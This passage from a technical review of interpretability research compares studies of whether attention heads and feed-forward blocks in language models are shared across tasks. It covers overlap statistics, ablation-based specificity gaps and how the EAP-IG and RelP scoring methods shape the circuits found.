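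A head can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The three inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium do the same job in the name and colour tasks, sending a suppressing signal about the words they attend to. The name task depends on them, but when Merullo and colleagues patched them on colour prompts, replacing their usual output, the right answer's lead grew by 1% to 3%.

A behavior can also depend on a set of heads without depending on any single one. Gupta and colleagues found that eight heads together carry most of the effect of a hint, then searched 40 to 50 heads in each of five models for a single head that the effect depends on. In four of the models, ablating the best candidate reduced hint-following by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. In the fifth, OLMo-2-7B, removing head 18.19 lowered hint-following from 58% to 48%, but it also lowered accuracy without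 a hint from 100% to 83%, so the model needs this head for more than hints.

Whether a head has the same function in two tasks depends on how broadly one describes that function. Head 26.9 in Gemma-2-9B responds to whichever fact the question concerns. One could describe this as a different function for each question, or as the single function of responding to the fact that earlier layers have selected.

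### What an overlap is worth

Most claims of sharing start from overlap, so it helps to know how much overlap chance would produce. Gupta and Gupta ranked all 336 heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and compared the top 8 before and after training. Two random sets of 8 would have very little in common:

expected overlap = 8 × 8 / 336 = 0.19 heads

There are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 8 heads from 336. Of these, 8 × 328 keep seven heads of a given set and replace one, and a single choice keeps all eight. The chance of sharing 7 or more is therefore

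(8 × 328 + 1) / (3.7 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹³

or about 7 in 10 trillion. The observed overlap of 7 or 8 is clearly not a coincidence.

The calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to score highly. If only ten heads ever did, because they perform a step the model needs for any text, two random sets of 8 from those ten would share 6.4 heads on average, and 7 or more 38% of the time. A tiny probability under the first assumption therefore rules out luck, but the shared heads could still be ones the model needs for any text.

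Results also need to be on the same scale before they can be compared. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two sets. Two sets of 8 heads that share 7 have 9 distinct heads between them, so their index is 7/9, or 0.78. The index for the name and colour tasks in GPT-2 Medium is also 0.78, with 25 shared heads out of 32 distinct ones. Random sets of the same size in that model would share about 2 heads, for an index of 0.04.

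### Six tasks in five models

To find out whether high overlap is limited to related tasks, Li and Subramani compared tasks that have little in common. They used two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of school science questions, one easier than the other. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as well as Qwen3 4B.

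The researchers scored every attention head and feed-forward block on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consists of the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples. Different examples of a task mostly used the same components. A median of 89% of an example's top components belonged to the task's circuit with one scoring method, and 78% with another.

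They then removed each circuit and tested the model on every task. For a task A,

specificity gap = fall in accuracy on A without A's circuit − average fall on A without another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowered the addition score by 60 points and removing the other tasks' circuits lowered it by 55 on average, the gap would be 5. A gap near zero means a task's own circuit is no more important to it than any other task's circuit. The table shows average gaps in percentage points for the two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. It also includes circuits made of neurons, the thousands of individual units inside each feed-forward block.

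| Model | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The circuits are not task-specific at the level of heads and blocks. The average of 5.4 for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. Replacing the components' outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9.

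The Gemma results with EAP-IG are weaker evidence than they seem. Gemma 2 2B has 26 feed-forward blocks, and its addition circuit consists of about 24 of them and no attention heads. A model that loses nearly all its feed-forward blocks will probably fail at any task, which forces the gap toward zero. Large circuits also explain the high overlap in these models. Two circuits of 22 blocks each, chosen at random from the 26, would already have an overlap index of about 0.73.

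Llama and Qwen provide a better test because attention heads make up at least 44% of each circuit. The gap is still close to zero with both methods. But these circuits also contain many feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits include between about 16 and all 28 of them. The experiment never removes the attention heads alone, so it can't show whether the heads that copy from a prompt are specific to tasks that require copying.

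Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks share from those that belong to only one, using stricter circuits whose components appear in every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found only for addition reduced the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt unrelated tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more.

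### Neurons and the components common to all six tasks

Neuron circuits, by contrast, are more specific to a task but less consistent across examples. Removing a task's own neurons does much more damage than removing another task's, except in the name task, where removing the neuron circuit did not change accuracy. In the median example, only about 4% of the example's neurons belonged to the task's circuit.

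A test with sparse autoencoders may explain that exception. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 features common to at least half of the name examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence.

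In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Each circuit contains so many feed-forward blocks that, even if they had been chosen at random, all six circuits would have shared three or four. The larger overlap suggests that these 14 blocks do something every task requires.

The other three components are attention heads. Head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention from the final position to the marker at the start of the text, so it probably does little. Head 9.21 divides its attention between that marker and the rest of the prompt, and it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

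Head 15.18, at a relative depth of 0.54, is the most relevant to grounding. It sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads send there. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the words for true and false in logic problems, and 47% to the names in the name task. It could be a general head that fetches whatever the task concerns. But Li and Subramani examined only its attention, on 16 prompts per task, so it is unknown what the head writes or whether any task depends on it.

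### Two scoring methods, two circuits

Which components a task seems to use depends heavily on how one scores them. Activation patching requires a separate run for each component, so Li and Subramani used two methods that estimate the results for all components at once. Both start from the same product:

estimated effect = (change in the component's output between two prompts) · (gradient)

The gradient is the rate at which the right answer's log-probability changes as the component's output changes. If the output would shift by 2 units in some direction and each unit lowers the log-probability by 0.3, the estimated effect is −0.6.

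EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts, because the gradient at one point can be near zero even for an important component. RelP (relevance patching) computes the gradient once, holding every head's attention weights constant.

RelP does not count a component's effect on where later heads attend. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work mainly through this effect, so RelP would probably underestimate their importance. This could be one reason RelP's circuits lie later in the network, although Li and Subramani did not test that explanation.

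The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks, addition and school science, had an index of 0.56. If the circuits are of equal size, they share about 37% of their components in the first case and 72% in the second. Changing the method therefore altered these circuits more than changing the task did. Someone comparing circuits from different papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

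### Evidence that goes beyond overlap

Merullo and colleagues took the overlap between the circuits for names and colours as evidence that GPT-2 Medium uses a similar procedure for both. Li and Subramani's results weaken that inference, because if unrelated tasks also share most of their components, two tasks can have similar circuits without using a similar procedure.

The objection applies only partly to GPT-2 Medium, because Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads. The feed-forward blocks that dominate the shared sets in newer models therefore can't explain the 78% overlap they found. They also found much less overlap with a task about date ranges. Their best evidence is the experiment that forced attention onto the wrong colours, which doesn't depend on overlap and supports the claim that the inhibition and mover heads do the same job in both tasks. They did not test whether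 unrelated tasks also need these heads.

Gupta and Gupta's recall control addresses that gap. None of the heads for following a false statement were among the top 8 for recall, and removing them barely affected recall. The two top-8 sets also shared no heads in the 3-billion-parameter version of the model.

So not every task needs the heads for following a false statement. But recall is only one control task, and the same heads might still matter for addition or logic. The high overlap in this study is between versions of one model on one task, so it doesn't show that different uses of the prompt share heads.

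Experiments on long documents come closer to showing that different tasks need the same components. The heads that Wu and colleagues found with the needle test also mattered for questions about news articles, but not for direct answers to general knowledge questions. Gema and colleagues found similar results in most models. Both experiments therefore test whether tasks that rely on the prompt need the same heads and whether tasks that don't can do without them.

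The search method limits what these results show about grounding in general. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the original retrieval score rewards only strict copying. A search that selects heads for copying will find heads that do the same job on every task. Something else must also direct these heads to the relevant text, since in some of Wu and colleagues' errors the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the document.

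The evidence from hints is similarly limited, because the four kinds of hint may share heads only because they all end in a choice of letter, as Chen and colleagues' comparison with swapped answer letters suggests. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by asking for an option's text instead of its letter and stating the wrong option's content in the hint. Patching the same heads then reversed 20% of the answers the hint had changed in Gemma-2-2b and 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4% and 0.3% for random heads. The heads therefore do more than select letters, but their effect is much smaller when the answer is not a letter.

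### The cases side by side

The table compares the main experiments. It lists the depths of the components each study treats as most important, and the last column uses the four meanings of sharing.

| Study | Model | Task | Method | Relative depth | Sharing tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small (base) | Names | Path patching | 0.75–0.83 | None, one task |
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium (base) | Names, colours | Path patching, forced attention | 0.63–0.79 | Overlap, same job |
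| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small (base) | False statement or memory | Direct contributions, changed attention | 0.75–0.92 | Overlap with the name task |
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B (base) | False capitals, other facts | Direct contributions, scaling a head | 0.63–0.79 | Common need, not found for other facts |
| Minder and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (tuned) | Instruction to use or ignore the context | Patching attention layers | 0.38–0.50 | None, one task |
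| He and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (base) | Copying a name | Limiting which layers attend to it | About 0.56, and 0.67 to the end | None, one task in five wordings |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-80K (base) for depth, Mistral-7B (tuned) for other tasks | Needle test, news, general knowledge | Attention to the copied word, masking | 0.19–0.59 | Common need, selective need |
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (tuned) | Four kinds of hint | Patching single heads, then sets | 0.50–0.63 | Overlap, common need |
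| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (tuned) | User opinions, swapped letters | Patching | Opinion from 0.38, answer from 0.53 | Common need, selective need |
| Gupta and Gupta | Qwen2.5-1.5B (tuned) | False statement, recall | Ablating every head | 0.07–0.54, one head at 0.96 | Overlap, selective need |
| Li and Subramani | Five models of 2–4 billion parameters (base and tuned) | Six tasks | Gradient estimates, ablation | Spread out, mostly later layers | Overlap, common need, selective need |

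No study in the table applies all four tests to attention heads alone. Such a study would have to find heads on several tasks that use the prompt, check what those heads write, and ablate them on those tasks and on recall and arithmetic.

The studies agree more on the order of the steps than on their depth, given here as a fraction of the model's layers. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads are at 0.58 to 0.67 and the name movers begin at 0.75. In GPT-2 Medium, the main content gatherers are at 0.46 to 0.50 and the main movers begin at 0.63. In Llama-3.1-8B, an opinion reaches the final position at about 0.38, and the model begins to select an answer at 0.53. Base and tuned models both show this order. Part of the order is unavoidable, because a head can influence only what comes after it, and Chen and colleagues divided the heads at layer 17 before ranking each group. But the steps did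 not have to be several layers apart, as they usually are in these models.

Much of the disagreement about depth comes from differences in method. The studies that rank heads by their direct effect on the logits all find them at a relative depth of 0.63 or later. Wu and colleagues' attention score and Gupta and Gupta's ablations, which include indirect effects, mostly identify heads before 0.60.

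Where researchers find heads also depends on which layers they search. Gupta and colleagues ranked only the heads in layers 10 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, so they could not have found any at a relative depth below 0.31 or above 0.69. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they first searched layers 8 to 20, then extended the search to layer 26 after seeing the results. The readers and writers they report for that model come from the extended search and are in layers 21 to 26 of 28, a relative depth of 0.75 to 0.93.

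Comparisons within one model confirm that the method has a large effect on how early the components appear. In almost every combination of model and task that Li and Subramani tested, EAP-IG found circuits of heads and blocks in earlier layers than RelP did. The cutoff also mattered. In every model, the top 1% of components were generally in earlier layers than the top 10% or 30%, except on addition in the Gemma models. A paper that reports only the strongest few components may therefore describe a model's components as early when a longer list would make them look late.

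The experiment by He and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it controls when the final position can attend to the name, instead of ranking components by their effect on the logits. It is therefore better evidence that copying itself happens in the second half of the network, at least for short prompts in Qwen3-8B. The early heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B are compatible with this because they may prepare information for later heads. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so they do not show that the early and late steps belong to one process.
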